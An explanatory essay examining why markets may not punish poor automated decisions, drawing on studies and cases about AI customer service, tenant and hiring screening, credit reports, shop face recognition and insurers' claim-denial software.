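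Buell and colleagues found that bank customers who did more of their banking by machine were no more satisfied than those who used tellers, but some were more likely to stay. Online banking and online bill payment take time to set up and learn, and a customer who switches banks has to do it all again. Going from none of one's transactions to all of them through these two channels was associated with a retention rate about 3.3 percentage points higher. Adjusting for satisfaction hardly changed that figure, so satisfaction explained almost none of the difference. Cash machines and automated phone lines work much the same at every bank, and using them made no difference to retention. Among the heaviest users, 94.8% of those who relied on online channels stayed, compared with 91.8% of those who relied on cash machines or phone menus.

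Buell and colleagues inferred switching costs from this pattern rather than measuring them. Customers who set up bill payment may also have been less likely to leave to begin with. But research on other industries broadly agrees. *How Procedural, Financial and Relational Switching Costs Affect Customer Satisfaction*, a meta-analysis of 233 effects from over 133,000 customers, found that satisfaction was less strongly linked to repeat purchases when switching suppliers took a lot of effort or meant giving up a relationship.

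### When the buyer can see the price but not the quality

A customer with no switching costs still needs to know which service is better. George Akerlof's 1970 article on the market for "lemons", or bad used cars, explained what can happen when buyers can't judge quality. Sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't, so buyers offer a price that suits an average car. Owners of good cars find this too low and keep them. The average car on sale is then worse, so buyers offer less, and owners withdraw more of the better cars. In the extreme case, no trade takes place, even though some buyers would happily pay for a good car.

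The same problem can drive down the quality of a service. The insurer that kept its clerks risked losing business this way, and it can happen even when a firm saves only wages by offering worse service. For example, suppose two broadband companies charge fees that just cover their costs. One has trained support staff, which costs $4 a month per customer and is worth $9 to the customer. The other has a chatbot that costs $1 and is worth $2. Their monthly fees are $44 and $41. A customer who knew all this would pay the extra $3 to get $7 more in value, but one comparing the two websites sees only the fees and picks the cheaper company. The company with the staff loses customers until it installs a chatbot too, and every customer ends up $4 a month worse off than with trained staff.

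Akerlof pointed out some remedies, including guarantees and brand names, which work best when customers can easily see a failure. A broadband company can credibly offer $50 to anyone who waits more than ten minutes on the phone, but a promise to judge every billing dispute correctly means little if customers can't tell whether the company kept it.

In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni gave the name credence goods to services whose value customers cannot fully judge even after buying them. When a mechanic replaces the brakes, the car's owner knows afterwards that the brakes work but not whether the old ones would have lasted another two years. The mechanic both gives the advice and profits from it. Darby and Karni argued that free competition does not eliminate the resulting fraud, because each seller weighs an extra sale today against the chance of losing the customer's future business, and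 some fraud is usually profitable.

Customer service is partly a credence good, meaning that customers cannot always judge its quality even after receiving it. If a chatbot fails to change a delivery address, the customer finds out when the parcel goes to the old address. If it wrongly tells the customer that a refund is no longer possible, the customer may believe the chatbot and never ask again.

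The better firm could try to educate its rival's customers, but *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) shows why this may not be profitable. The paper is about hidden extra charges, such as the price of ink for a cheap printer. Suppose an account costs any bank $100 a year to run. The first bank charges a flat $100. The second charges $80 plus a $40 penalty fee that a careful customer can avoid with $5 worth of effort. Half of the second bank's customers don't know about the fee and pay it, so the bank collects $100 per customer on average and breaks even.

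Now the first bank runs an advertisement explaining the fee. An unaware customer who sees it learns how to avoid the fee and can bank with the second bank for $85, including the effort. That is still cheaper than $100 at the first bank, so the customer stays with the second bank, and the first bank has paid for the advertisement without gaining a customer. Gabaix and Laibson found that firms can go on hiding charges even in highly competitive markets where advertising costs nothing. Careful customers don't want this to change, because careless customers pay for their discount.

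Poor support can survive in a similar way. If a company's regular customers know which menu option leads to a person, they get decent help and still pay the chatbot company's price. A rival that warned the other customers about the chatbot would mostly teach them how to reach a person instead of winning them over.

### How AI customer service compares with people

Paying customers most often meet AI in customer service, and a few firms have tested it there against their own staff. The largest of these tests with published details took place in August 2024 on Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping platform. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alibaba randomly split 647 customer service workers into two groups. One group handled all its chats as before. In the other, an AI agent took the standard requests while the workers supervised it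 and answered everything else. The data cover 680,676 chats, of which 5.8% were simple enough for the AI.

The AI did not finish most of even those. Of the 11,069 chats it handled, it completed 35% without help, and a person took over the rest. The researchers matched each chat with a similar one that a person had handled from start to finish:

| What happened | Share of AI chats | Time taken | Customers back within a week | Rating out of five |
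| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | no clear change | −0.86 |
| Software handed over a request the AI couldn't handle | 44.1% | +19.1% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Software handed over a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |

Across all standard requests, chats became 16.8% shorter and ratings fell by 0.41 points, with no clear change in how often customers came back about the same problem. Workers with fewer routine chats did slightly better on difficult ones, where ratings rose by 0.09 points. Because difficult chats far outnumbered routine ones, the platform as a whole became a little faster without a measurable change in quality.

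Even with people handling nearly all the chats, 43% of customers came back within seven days about the same problem. By that measure, the AI did about as well as people on the chats it finished alone. But the measure is imperfect because customers who give up or accept a wrong answer don't come back either.

Ratings have the opposite problem, because people may mark a machine down for being a machine. *Service bots turn off customers* (University of Alberta, 2023) describes experiments in which Noah Castelo's team randomly assigned people to a human or a chatbot, and sometimes told them that the chatbot was human. Whether people believed they were dealing with a human or a bot affected how satisfied they were. In one experiment, a bot overcame this bias by being much faster than a person. Taobao's AI was also much faster, but customers still rated it nearly a point lower. They may therefore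 have disliked something more than the idea of a bot, though the experiment can't show what.

The clearest harm was to customers who were already annoyed when a person took over. Workers wrote fewer messages to them, replied more slowly and did less to find a solution. The researchers suggest that the workers thought these chats would go badly whatever they did. Alibaba also paid for the standard chats by volume alone, without the quality bonus that applied to the others, so workers had little to gain from putting effort into a difficult chat. Some of the gap may arise because customers who lose their temper with an AI had harder problems from the start, and matching can only partly correct for that.

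*Narrative Violation*, by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, found a similar pattern in support for business customers. Customers were twice as likely to give one or two stars when only AI had dealt with their request. When the AI handed over to a person at the right point, they were as satisfied as with people alone. The analysis used ordinary support records, so the requests that AI handled alone may have differed in other ways.

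AI models have improved a great deal since August 2024, and today's agents would surely finish more than 35% of Taobao's standard chats. But Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the researchers, thinks full automation is still some way off. "The technology is just not there yet," she says in Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*.

The effect of deploying AI also depends on what it replaces. *Effects of Voice-Based Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Customer Service* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studied a telephone company that replaced its menu system with a voice assistant. Complaints fell overall, but they rose when the assistant misheard people. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) includes a retail experiment with 44,614 shoppers who had questions before buying. Without the AI, these shoppers got an automatic message that nobody was available,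 which even an imperfect chatbot could easily improve on. The platform reserved its few human agents for people who had already bought something, since their problems were more urgent.

That platform's choice goes against the idea that firms court new customers and neglect existing ones. But switching costs there are low, because a shopper can buy the next item elsewhere in a minute.

Firms can judge AI more easily in sales, because a lost sale shows up the same day. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) compared an AI sales agent, which told visitors it was an AI, with the 59 people who staffed live chat on 20 retail and travel websites. The researchers decided beforehand that the AI would be good enough if they could rule out that it converted over 10% fewer visitors than the staff did, reasoning that a much cheaper agent is worth a modest loss of sales. A firm can make that tradeoff sensibly when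 it bears the loss itself, but when a chatbot handles complaints, the customer bears most of the loss.

### Whether customers leave afterwards

Surveys suggest that AI service drives away many customers. In a poll of 1,001 American adults, over half said they would give an automated system no more than three minutes before walking away (Tangermann, *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI*, Futurism magazine, 2026). Parloa, which sells AI customer service, commissioned the poll. The survey company Qualtrics found that nearly one in five people who had used AI for customer service got no benefit from it (*AI-Powered Customer Service Fails at Four Times the Rate of Other Tasks*, 2025).

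These figures are weak evidence of how many customers actually leave. Buell and colleagues cite research showing that people overstate how likely they are to switch, and in their own study, whether bank customers stayed depended on how much trouble it would be to leave. The Taobao experiment recorded ratings and repeat contacts, neither of which would reveal a customer who quietly stopped shopping there.

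The consultancy Gartner (2026) found that only 27% of customers would try a chatbot again after a bad experience with one. Avoiding a chatbot is a much weaker reaction than leaving the company. Most customers who avoid it would presumably just ask for a person next time, and the company would lose some of its savings but none of its revenue. Some firms do change course. The payments company Klarna brought people back after cutting most of its customer service staff.

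### Getting through to a person

Asking for a person only helps if the company makes one available. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reviewed bank chatbots in 2023 and warned that customers could end up in "repetitive loops of unhelpful jargon" with no way to reach a human. It also warned that a chatbot might fail to recognize when a customer was invoking a legal right, such as the right to dispute a charge. The review didn't measure how often these problems happen.

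Such obstacles can be profitable, and they predate AI. In *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers*, Dukes and Zhu (2019) modeled companies whose first-level agents can pay out little, so a customer with a larger claim has to go through extra trouble to reach a manager. Suppose a customer has a fair claim to $50, and reaching a manager takes $30 worth of time and irritation. The customer can gain at most $20 by persisting, so the first-level agent can settle the claim with a $20 credit. The company keeps the other $30 without having to refuse the claim.

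The hassle discourages people with no real claim, which keeps prices down for everyone else. But it falls hardest on people with the least time or patience. According to a University of Minnesota summary of the research, women and Black and Latino customers may face higher hassle costs, which could lead companies that serve them to charge more for lower quality.

Zhu adds that companies that depend on long-term customers make redress easier to get and charge higher prices to pay for it. This restraint works only while customers are free to leave. A bank has less reason to give customers access to a manager if they stay because moving their bill payments is a nuisance.

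A chatbot changes this calculation by making the first level so cheap. A company that kept customers talking to call center staff for half an hour had to pay the staff for that time. A chatbot can keep them talking for almost nothing, so the delay wastes only the customer's time. Customers might eventually respond by having their own AI agents wait in the queue, argue the claim or even move the account to another bank.

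Many people currently try to avoid chatbots altogether. In the Parloa poll, more than half of respondents said they had tried to get around one, and 43.9% of those had yelled "human" or "person". In *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025) ran online experiments with real payoffs and found that people were more willing to use a chatbot when it performed better, but avoided one that might only pass them on to a second stage.

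PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that from January 1, 2027, a California law will give large companies 15 minutes to try to connect a customer who asks for a person. Otherwise, they must call the customer back. The law applies to companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue that offer a customer service chatbot, according to Faisal's *California Gives Customers the Right to a Human Agent* (2026).

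### When the company closes the account

Sometimes the company ends the relationship though the customer wants to stay. Banks use software to look for signs of money laundering, and platforms use it to look for fraud and illegal content. A customer whom the software wrongly flags can lose an account without learning why. American law forbids a bank to tell customers that it has reported them to the authorities as suspicious.

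Threatening to leave has no effect here, because the company has already decided that it can do without the customer. Suppose a bank's software flags 100 accounts, each of which earns the bank $150 a year, and only one belongs to a criminal. If keeping that one would cost the bank $50,000 in expected fines, closing all 100 loses $15,000 in income but leaves the bank $35,000 better off, and 99 innocent people have to find another bank. Paying staff to investigate each account is worthwhile for the bank only if it costs less than the $14,850 a year that the innocent customers bring in, or about $149 per flagged account, because the bank's calculation leaves out the harm to those customers.

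That harm can be large when there is no close substitute. The *New York Times* reported in 2022 on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his toddler's infection for a doctor. Google's systems flagged the pictures as child abuse, and the company closed his account, which held his email, photographs and phone number. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google did not give the account back. He could open an account with another company the same day, but he lost everything stored in the old one, including ten years of messages, without having chosen to switch.

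One such case can't establish how common these mistakes are, and Google has strong legal and moral reasons to act quickly on material of this kind. But the case does show how little a customer's future business is worth to a company with very many customers, compared with the risk of keeping the wrong one.

### What reviews and repeat purchases reveal

Customers can read reviews as well as rely on their own judgment, and a company that treats people badly should collect bad ones. Reviews work well for services that many people use often and can judge straight away, such as restaurants, taxis and food delivery. If a delivery company's software keeps sending drivers to the wrong address, its ratings will drop within days and its customers can try another app that evening. Business customers can often test suppliers as well. For example, a company that buys customer support for its clients can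 try two suppliers side by side and count the complaints about each.

Reviews work much less well for problems that few customers run into. Suppose an insurer has a rating of 4.5 stars, and 5% of its customers make a claim each year. New claims software treats half of those claimants so badly that they change their rating to one star. Only 2.5% of customers are affected, so the average falls to about 4.41. Someone choosing an insurer would hardly notice, though claims are the reason to have insurance.

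Some of those claimants believe the refusal was correct, so they won't write a bad review. Others won't write any review. On Taobao, which invited a rating after every chat, customers rated only 17% of chats.

Repeat business is a better sign of quality for a supermarket than for a bank. Shoppers can easily go elsewhere each week, but a bank's customers may stay only because their bill payments are already set up.

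## Decisions about people who are not the customer

Shoppers can change supermarkets and bank customers can, with some trouble, move their accounts, but apartment applicants can't choose the company that scores their applications. The landlord chooses it, even when an application fee covers the cost. Hiring, lending and shop security often work the same way. A vendor sells a score, a report or a face match, the deployer acts on it, and a mistake harms someone who is not the vendor's customer. Health insurance that employers buy for their staff and debts that lenders hand to outside collectors have much the same structure.

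### What the buyer sees

A landlord can make a mistake by accepting a tenant who stops paying or by rejecting one who would have paid every month. The landlord loses money on the first mistake and is sure to notice it, but never learns of the second because the rejected tenant rents somewhere else.

In an invented example, 1,000 people apply to rent from a large landlord, and 800 of them would pay reliably. The landlord replaces its staff's judgment with a strict scoring system.

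| Outcome | Staff | Software | What the landlord sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reliable tenant accepted | 720 | 560 | Rent arrives |
| Reliable tenant rejected | 80 | 240 | Nothing |
| Unreliable tenant accepted | 60 | 30 | Unpaid rent, perhaps an eviction |
| Unreliable tenant rejected | 140 | 170 | Nothing |

The software makes 270 mistakes and the staff make 140, so the software is less capable than the staff. But the landlord only sees how the accepted tenants turn out. Among those, the share who stop paying falls from 7.7% to 5.1%, so the software looks like an improvement. The landlord's accounts don't show the 160 extra reliable tenants the software turned away.

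A landlord who judges vendors by unpaid rent will tend to prefer the strictest one. Landlords would see little evidence of a vendor's work to avoid wrong rejections, but they would blame the vendor for every bad tenant it let through. Vendors also have a reason to match records to applicants loosely. A landlord could lose months of rent if a report misses a real eviction, but can move on to the next applicant if it wrongly includes a stranger's.

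Staff don't find out about their wrong rejections either, but when many landlords buy the same software, they can all wrongly reject the same people. Suppose a reliable tenant applies to five landlords, each of whom rejects 30% of reliable tenants, as in the table. The chance that all five reject the tenant is about 1 in 400 if they make their mistakes independently, but 30% if they use the same score with the same cutoff. Normally a landlord could profit by renting to the reliable tenants its competitors wrongly reject, but not if it uses the same software and rejects them too.

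### Tenant screening: SafeRent

SafeRent Solutions, formerly CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, sells landlords reports on rental applicants across the United States. Its reports included a score and could recommend accepting or declining the applicant. Applicants who used housing vouchers, public subsidies that pay part of the rent, sued in Massachusetts in 2022. According to The Verge's *AI Landlord Screening Tool Will Stop Scoring Low-Income Tenants After Discrimination Suit* (2024), they alleged that the scores disproportionately harmed voucher holders, specifically Black and Hispanic ones. They mainly objected that the score relied heavily on credit history and ignored the voucher, which made the rent much more likely to be paid.

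One of the applicants, Mary Louis, had sent references showing that she had paid her rent on time for 16 years. She could complain only to the management company, which had handed over the decision. The Associated Press reported that the company told her it took no appeals and couldn't override the screening result.

SafeRent argued that it shouldn't be liable because landlords made the final decision. According to ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*, the applicants' lawyers and the US Department of Justice replied that the score still affected who got housing, and the judge let those claims go ahead. Otherwise, landlords could have blamed the score while SafeRent blamed the landlords' decisions.

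The case settled for $2.275 million, and the court approved the settlement on November 20, 2024. SafeRent admitted no wrongdoing. For five years it will not give landlords a score or a score-based recommendation for voucher holders. *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (Bloomberg Law, 2024) reports that landlords must certify that an applicant has no voucher before they can get a score. If SafeRent develops a new score, a third party acceptable to the plaintiffs must validate it, according to Fortune (2024).

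There seem to be no public reports of landlords dropping SafeRent over its scores. The settlement covers applicants going back to May 2020, so the practice took four and a half years to change, and it changed because of a lawsuit. Nobody has published an error rate for the score or compared it with landlords' own judgment, so it could even have been better than their judgment on average while failing voucher holders badly.

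### Hiring: Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organizations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its AI hiring tools and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours. He complained to the federal employment regulator in June 2021. The regulator dismissed the complaint in November 2022, and he sued Workday the following February. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that Workday trains its AI on employers' current workforces, which could reproduce existing biases. Workday disputes this and says its tools assess qualifications.

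Mobley was not a Workday customer and never applied to work there, so his case rests on the argument that Workday acted as an "agent" of the employers. In July 2024 the court allowed the case to proceed on that basis (Law and the Workplace, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, 2025). The judge rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, but let the plaintiffs argue that its tools had a disproportionate effect. In May 2025 she allowed people over 40 to join a collective age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have done so.

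In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to certify much larger classes of applicants. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked the judge to break up the group bringing age claims. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and said there was no evidence that its AI had scored most of the people who joined. Employers have to switch on the disputed features, which compare résumés with job postings, measure how well an application fits a vacancy, and bring up past applicants. The judge will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

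The plaintiffs suing Workday described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Workday offers this as a reason to doubt that its tools caused the rejections, and it may be right. But the similarity also means that an applicant can't tell from the outcome whether software was involved. The data the plaintiffs obtained from Workday don't include applicants' ages, so their expert could not analyze age.

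Nearly four years after Mobley sued Workday, there is no public error rate for its tools and no ruling on whether they discriminate. Part of the delay came from the plaintiffs' side, and by January 2026 the judge had accused their lawyers of unreasonable delays. There is also no sign that employers have left Workday over the case, and they probably have little reason to. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say that its recruiting software handled more than 356 million applications in 2024, which led to more than 27 million job offers. That is about 13 applications per offer, so an employer who wrongly rejects a good applicant will often have another.

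### Credit and background reports

Errors in credit reports are better measured than errors in tenant scores or hiring tools, because the US Congress ordered a study of them. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had 1,001 people go through their reports with expert help and dispute any mistakes. In its 2012 results, 26% of participants found at least one potentially important error. After disputes, the credit bureaus changed the reports of 21%, and 13% saw their credit score change. About 5% moved into a better risk category, which could mean a cheaper loan.

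The errors came mostly from ordinary record-keeping and matching software rather than machine learning, and the volunteers may not have been typical. But a lender reading one of these reports wouldn't have noticed the errors, because an applicant with a wrongly low score looks like a bad risk. If the lender refuses the loan, it never finds out that the applicant would have repaid it. The applicant can't avoid the bureaus either, since lenders report to them and buy from them whatever the borrower thinks.

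American law partly makes up for this by giving people a right to complain. A credit bureau must normally investigate a dispute within 30 days. An employer who plans to reject someone because of a background report must first show them the report. The bureau usually passes the dispute to the lender that supplied the data and accepts the lender's answer, which doesn't help much if the lender's own records are wrong. In an FTC follow-up with people whose disputes had not been fully resolved, nearly 70% still believed that some of the information was wrong. They may have been mistaken, but they had little recourse left except to sue.

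Legal pressure also led to the biggest cleanup of credit reports. After settling with more than 30 state attorneys general in 2015, the three national credit bureaus removed nearly all civil court judgments from their reports in 2017, because the records often lacked enough detail to link them reliably to the right person.

Criminal background checks look worse. In *The Problem with Criminal Records*, Sarah Lageson and Robert Stewart (2024) compared the official state records of 101 people with commercial background checks. In the regulated reports that employers use, 60% of participants had at least one entry that did not match their official record, and 90% had at least one official entry missing. The sample is small and includes only people with records in one state.

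The missing entries complicate the argument that buyers press vendors to avoid accepting the wrong people, since employers would want to prevent these errors. A likely explanation is that employers rarely see these errors either. If a report misses a conviction and the new hire never causes trouble, the employer has no reason to doubt the report. Unpaid rent gives landlords a much clearer sign of a screening error than most employers get.

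### Face recognition in shops: Rite Aid

The drugstore chain Rite Aid used face recognition from October 2012 to July 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. The software compared camera images of everyone who came in with a database of at least tens of thousands of people and alerted an employee's phone when it found a match. For most entries, staff were to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused.

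Rite Aid did not keep reliable records of false matches, so nobody knows the error rate. But the FTC's complaint (2023) listed matches that were almost certainly wrong. In five days, the software matched one person's picture more than 900 times in over 130 shops across the country. Between December 2019 and July 2020, over 5,000 alerts came from shops more than 100 miles from the shop that had added the suspect to the system. More than 2,000 alerts would have required the same person to be in distant places at nearly the same time. In one case, staff called the police on a Black woman after the software matched her to a picture they described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair". In another, an employee searched an 11-year-old girl, who was so distraught that her mother missed work, as CBS News reported.

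These people were Rite Aid's own shoppers, so the company had more to lose than a landlord who rejects a stranger. But it didn't tell shoppers about the system and ordered staff not to. A shopper followed by a guard might have blamed the guard, or prejudice, and had no way of knowing that software had picked them out.

Rite Aid bought the technology without asking the first vendor how accurate it was. The vendor's contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentifying people. An internal presentation that argued for expanding the program listed only one risk, "[m]edia attention and customer acceptance". Rite Aid had considered the market penalty but not the harm to people the software misidentified.

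Rite Aid began moving in 2018 from FaceFirst, whose system had high error rates, to another supplier, DeepCam, according to a Gizmodo article citing Reuters. Staff recorded thousands of false matches from December 2019, after this move had begun. The newer system let employees report a bad match, but the FTC alleged that Rite Aid did not make sure they did. So a buyer that changes vendors may still put little pressure on either of them to be accurate if it doesn't count the errors.

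Media attention eventually ended the program. According to Fortune (2023), Rite Aid abandoned it in July 2020, nearly eight years after it started, following a Reuters investigation. The FTC brought its case in December 2023, after claims over opioid prescriptions had helped bankrupt the company. In the settlement, Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance and agreed to delete the images and any algorithms built with them. If it uses such a system again, it must tell people when it adds them to a database or acts against them, and answer their complaints in writing. Rite Aid called the program a limited pilot and noted that it had stopped before the FTC began investigating.

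### When rejecting good people costs the buyer

The best reply to this is that a landlord with an empty apartment or an employer with an unfilled job also loses money by rejecting good applicants. In the 1950s, the economist Gary Becker made a similar argument about discrimination. An employer that refuses to hire capable workers has to pay more for the rest, and less prejudiced competitors can hire the people it turned away. If the argument holds for screening software, bad software should cost its buyers money whether or not applicants can complain.

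It does hold in some markets, and the landlord from the table shows when. To fill 100 apartments, the landlord needs about 128 applicants with its staff and about 169 with the software, because the software rejects more people. But with the software, the number of tenants who stop paying falls from 7.7 to 5.1. If each such tenant costs the landlord $5,000 in lost rent and legal fees, the software saves about $13,000. That is about $316 for each of the 41 extra applicants, or a little over five days' rent on an $1,800-a-month apartment.

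If each extra applicant delays a letting by less than five days, the landlord does better with the software, even though it makes nearly twice as many mistakes. If the delay is two weeks, the landlord loses nearly $35,000 in rent to save $13,000, and has good reason to get rid of the software. In a city with a housing shortage, the next applicant may already be waiting. A hospital that can't find enough nurses is in the opposite position, because every good nurse it turns away leaves shifts to fill.

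Even then, the buyer has to connect the loss with the software. A manager with an empty apartment or unfilled job may conclude that there are too few good applicants when the screening was actually too strict.

An employer can do better by measuring how its hires turn out, and how long they stay is easy to count. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a computer-scored test for low-skilled service jobs. After the test arrived, new hires stayed about 15% longer, and managers who overruled its recommendations more often hired workers who left sooner. This is fairly strong evidence that a simple scoring system can beat the human baseline. But a firm that tracks only the people it hires doesn't learn how the people it rejected would have done. To find out, it has to hire some applicants it would normally turn away, or try two methods on comparable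 applicants and see which finds more good workers.

### An experiment with an AI interviewer

The recruitment firm PSG Global Solutions hires people for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines on behalf of large companies. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned its applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent told applicants that it was an AI and followed the same interview guide as the recruiters. In every group, a human recruiter then reviewed the interview and a standardized test and decided whether to make an offer. The main results compare the 53,660 applications assigned to either a human or an AI interviewer, leaving out applicants who were given a choice.

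Of the applicants assigned to the AI interviewer, 9.73% received an offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a human. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to still be in it a month later. Among those who accepted an offer, the AI group did slightly better on both measures, so the firm wasn't simply lowering its standards. In a newer version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also find no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

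The results suggest that the firm had unknowingly been losing good workers by using human interviews. According to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, about 60% of the firm's recruiters had predicted that AI interviews would be worse. Jabarian and Henkel attribute the improvement to the AI's consistency. It covered more of the required topics and drew out more of the information that recruiters use, while human interviewers varied more. Applicants rated the two kinds of interview about equally, though they found the AI less natural. Among those who answered a survey, 3.3% of the AI group reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% of the human group.

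About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and technical faults affected 7% of interviews. Recruiters also took longer to review interviews they hadn't conducted, so among applicants who eventually started work, the median time from first contact to first day rose from 19 days to 22.

The AI interviewer's price also mattered, because recruiters' wages in the Philippines are low. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview there costs about $2.48 and an AI interview between $1.30 and $3.03, depending on the vendor. Assuming a setup cost of $10,000, the AI pays for itself after about 8,500 interviews at the lowest price and never at the highest. In a high-wage country, it would pay for itself after 2,000 to 3,000 interviews at any of these prices.

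This was also an unusually favorable setting for good AI. The firm judges its hiring by whether people start and stay, so it can see the results within weeks. It also tries to reach applicants quickly because they might go to a competitor. Both conditions make a wrong rejection expensive. And because people made every hiring decision, the experiment provides little evidence about software that rejects applicants without human review. Jabarian cautions that voice AI is probably best suited to high-volume, structured jobs. After the study, he became the firm's unpaid chief AI economist, though the firm had no role in the analysis.

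An employer's gains don't necessarily reach all its applicants. When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78% picked the AI, and those who did had somewhat lower test scores. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model that Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi built from the same experiment. In the model, if the firm ignores which interviewer people choose, it hires more weak applicants and is worse off, while workers as a group gain. If it treats the choice as a sign of ability, its hiring improves, but weaker applicants do worse than if it had assigned interviewers at random.

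*Better Together* (2025) found larger gains in recruiting junior software developers. The researchers randomly assigned 37,000 applicants either to ordinary résumé screening or to a process that included an AI interview. The same human interviewers then assessed everyone who got through, without knowing which process they had come from. About 53% of those from the AI process passed the human interview, compared with 29% of the others. But the AI also favored younger applicants with less experience. An employer could be happy with a system like this even if it gave older applicants grounds for the kind of age discrimination claim that Workday is now fighting.

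## Health insurance claim denials

A health insurer saves the price of the treatment when its software wrongly denies a claim, whereas an employer whose software rejects good applicants may be left with unfilled jobs.

### Who chooses the plan

Employers choose most private health plans in the United States, and their staff pick from the plans offered, which may be only one. Most insured people under 65 are in plans that employers fund themselves, where the employer pays the medical bills and hires an insurer to process the claims. When the insurer denies a claim under one of these plans, the employer keeps the money it would have paid.

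Medicare is the federal health program for people aged 65 and over. More than half of its members now get their benefits through Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run. The government pays the insurer a set amount for each member, so the insurer gains when a member uses less care. Members choose their plans, usually during an enrollment period each fall.

Either way, people find out how a plan handles a large claim only when they fall ill, and by then enrollment has usually closed.

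### How nH Predict worked

nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home after leaving the hospital. Its maker, NaviHealth, has belonged since 2020 to UnitedHealth Group, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, and has also worked for Humana and several regional insurers. Much of what the public knows about the tool comes from Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, who obtained internal documents and interviewed former employees. They describe a process with four steps:

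1. A case manager enters the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities, such as how much help the patient needs to eat or use the toilet.
2. The software finds similar patients in a database of about six million past cases and predicts the length of the stay and a discharge date.
3. The case manager follows the patient's progress and recommends either more care or an end to payment.
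4. A doctor working for NaviHealth makes the final decision.

UnitedHealth therefore has a point when it says the tool doesn't deny care. The dispute is about how freely staff could depart from its predictions. According to internal documents, case managers in 2022 had to keep their patients' total days within 3% of the software's prediction, and in 2023 the target fell to less than 1%. Amber Lynch, a former case manager, says NaviHealth fired her for missing her goals, including this one, and for filing paperwork late. UnitedHealth says NaviHealth doesn't give employees incentives to use the tool to deny care. NaviHealth says it calculates the 1% figure from company-wide data, uses it as one of several measures, and doesn't apply it to individual patients.

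The target's effect depends heavily on whether it applied to the company or to each case manager. Suppose the software predicts 20 days for every patient and is right on average, but patients' actual needs typically vary by about 8 days either way. One case manager described a caseload of 27 patients. The software would predict a total of 540 days for them, and the 1% target would allow about 5 more, but chance alone would typically move the total by about 42 days in either direction. A case manager who gave every patient exactly the right amount of care would miss the target about 45% of the time. Across 100,000 patients the variation would nearly cancel out, so a company with accurate predictions would easily meet the target. A target that is a reasonable check on the company's spending can therefore give an individual case manager a reason to send sick people home.

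NaviHealth has published no study of the predictions' accuracy. The tool learns from how long past patients stayed, which is different from how long they needed to stay. Ziad Obermeyer, a doctor who studies bias in algorithms, pointed out to Ross and Herman that some patients leave nursing homes early because they can't pay. Predictions based on averages are also least suitable for the sickest patients.

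Shorter stays aren't necessarily mistakes. For decades, nursing homes had kept some Medicare patients longer than necessary because it was profitable. Most people would rather be at home, where they are also less likely to catch an infection. Several former employees thought the software was useful and objected only to how managers applied it. But the insurer also had a financial interest in shorter stays. A 2022 paper by company executives reported that NaviHealth reduced spending by more than 20% per episode of care, and Ross and Herman estimate that UnitedHealth saves several hundred million dollars a year. The government caps the profits that Medicare Advantage insurers can keep, which should limit their gain from denials. But an insurer can pay clinics and care companies that it owns, and the cap doesn't apply to their profits.

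Dolores Millam broke her leg in 2020, and her doctor told her to keep weight off it for at least six weeks. The algorithm predicted a 15-day stay, and UnitedHealthcare stopped paying a few days after the predicted end date, when staff still had to move her with a mechanical lift. She lost an appeal to the insurer and another to an outside reviewer. She went home in late October with a bill of almost $40,000, and a month later a judge ruled that the insurer should have paid all of it.

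Rulings like this one show that some of the denials were wrong, and the internal documents show that the targets existed. A 2024 Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using NaviHealth and its tool, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. That finding doesn't show how many of the extra denials were wrong. The broader claim that UnitedHealth let the software override doctors remains an allegation, which the company denies.

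### How PxDx worked

Cigna's PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", is a much simpler system. It compares two codes on a doctor's bill, one for the test or treatment and one for the patient's condition. Cigna pays if the pair is on its list and otherwise sends the claim to one of its doctors for denial.

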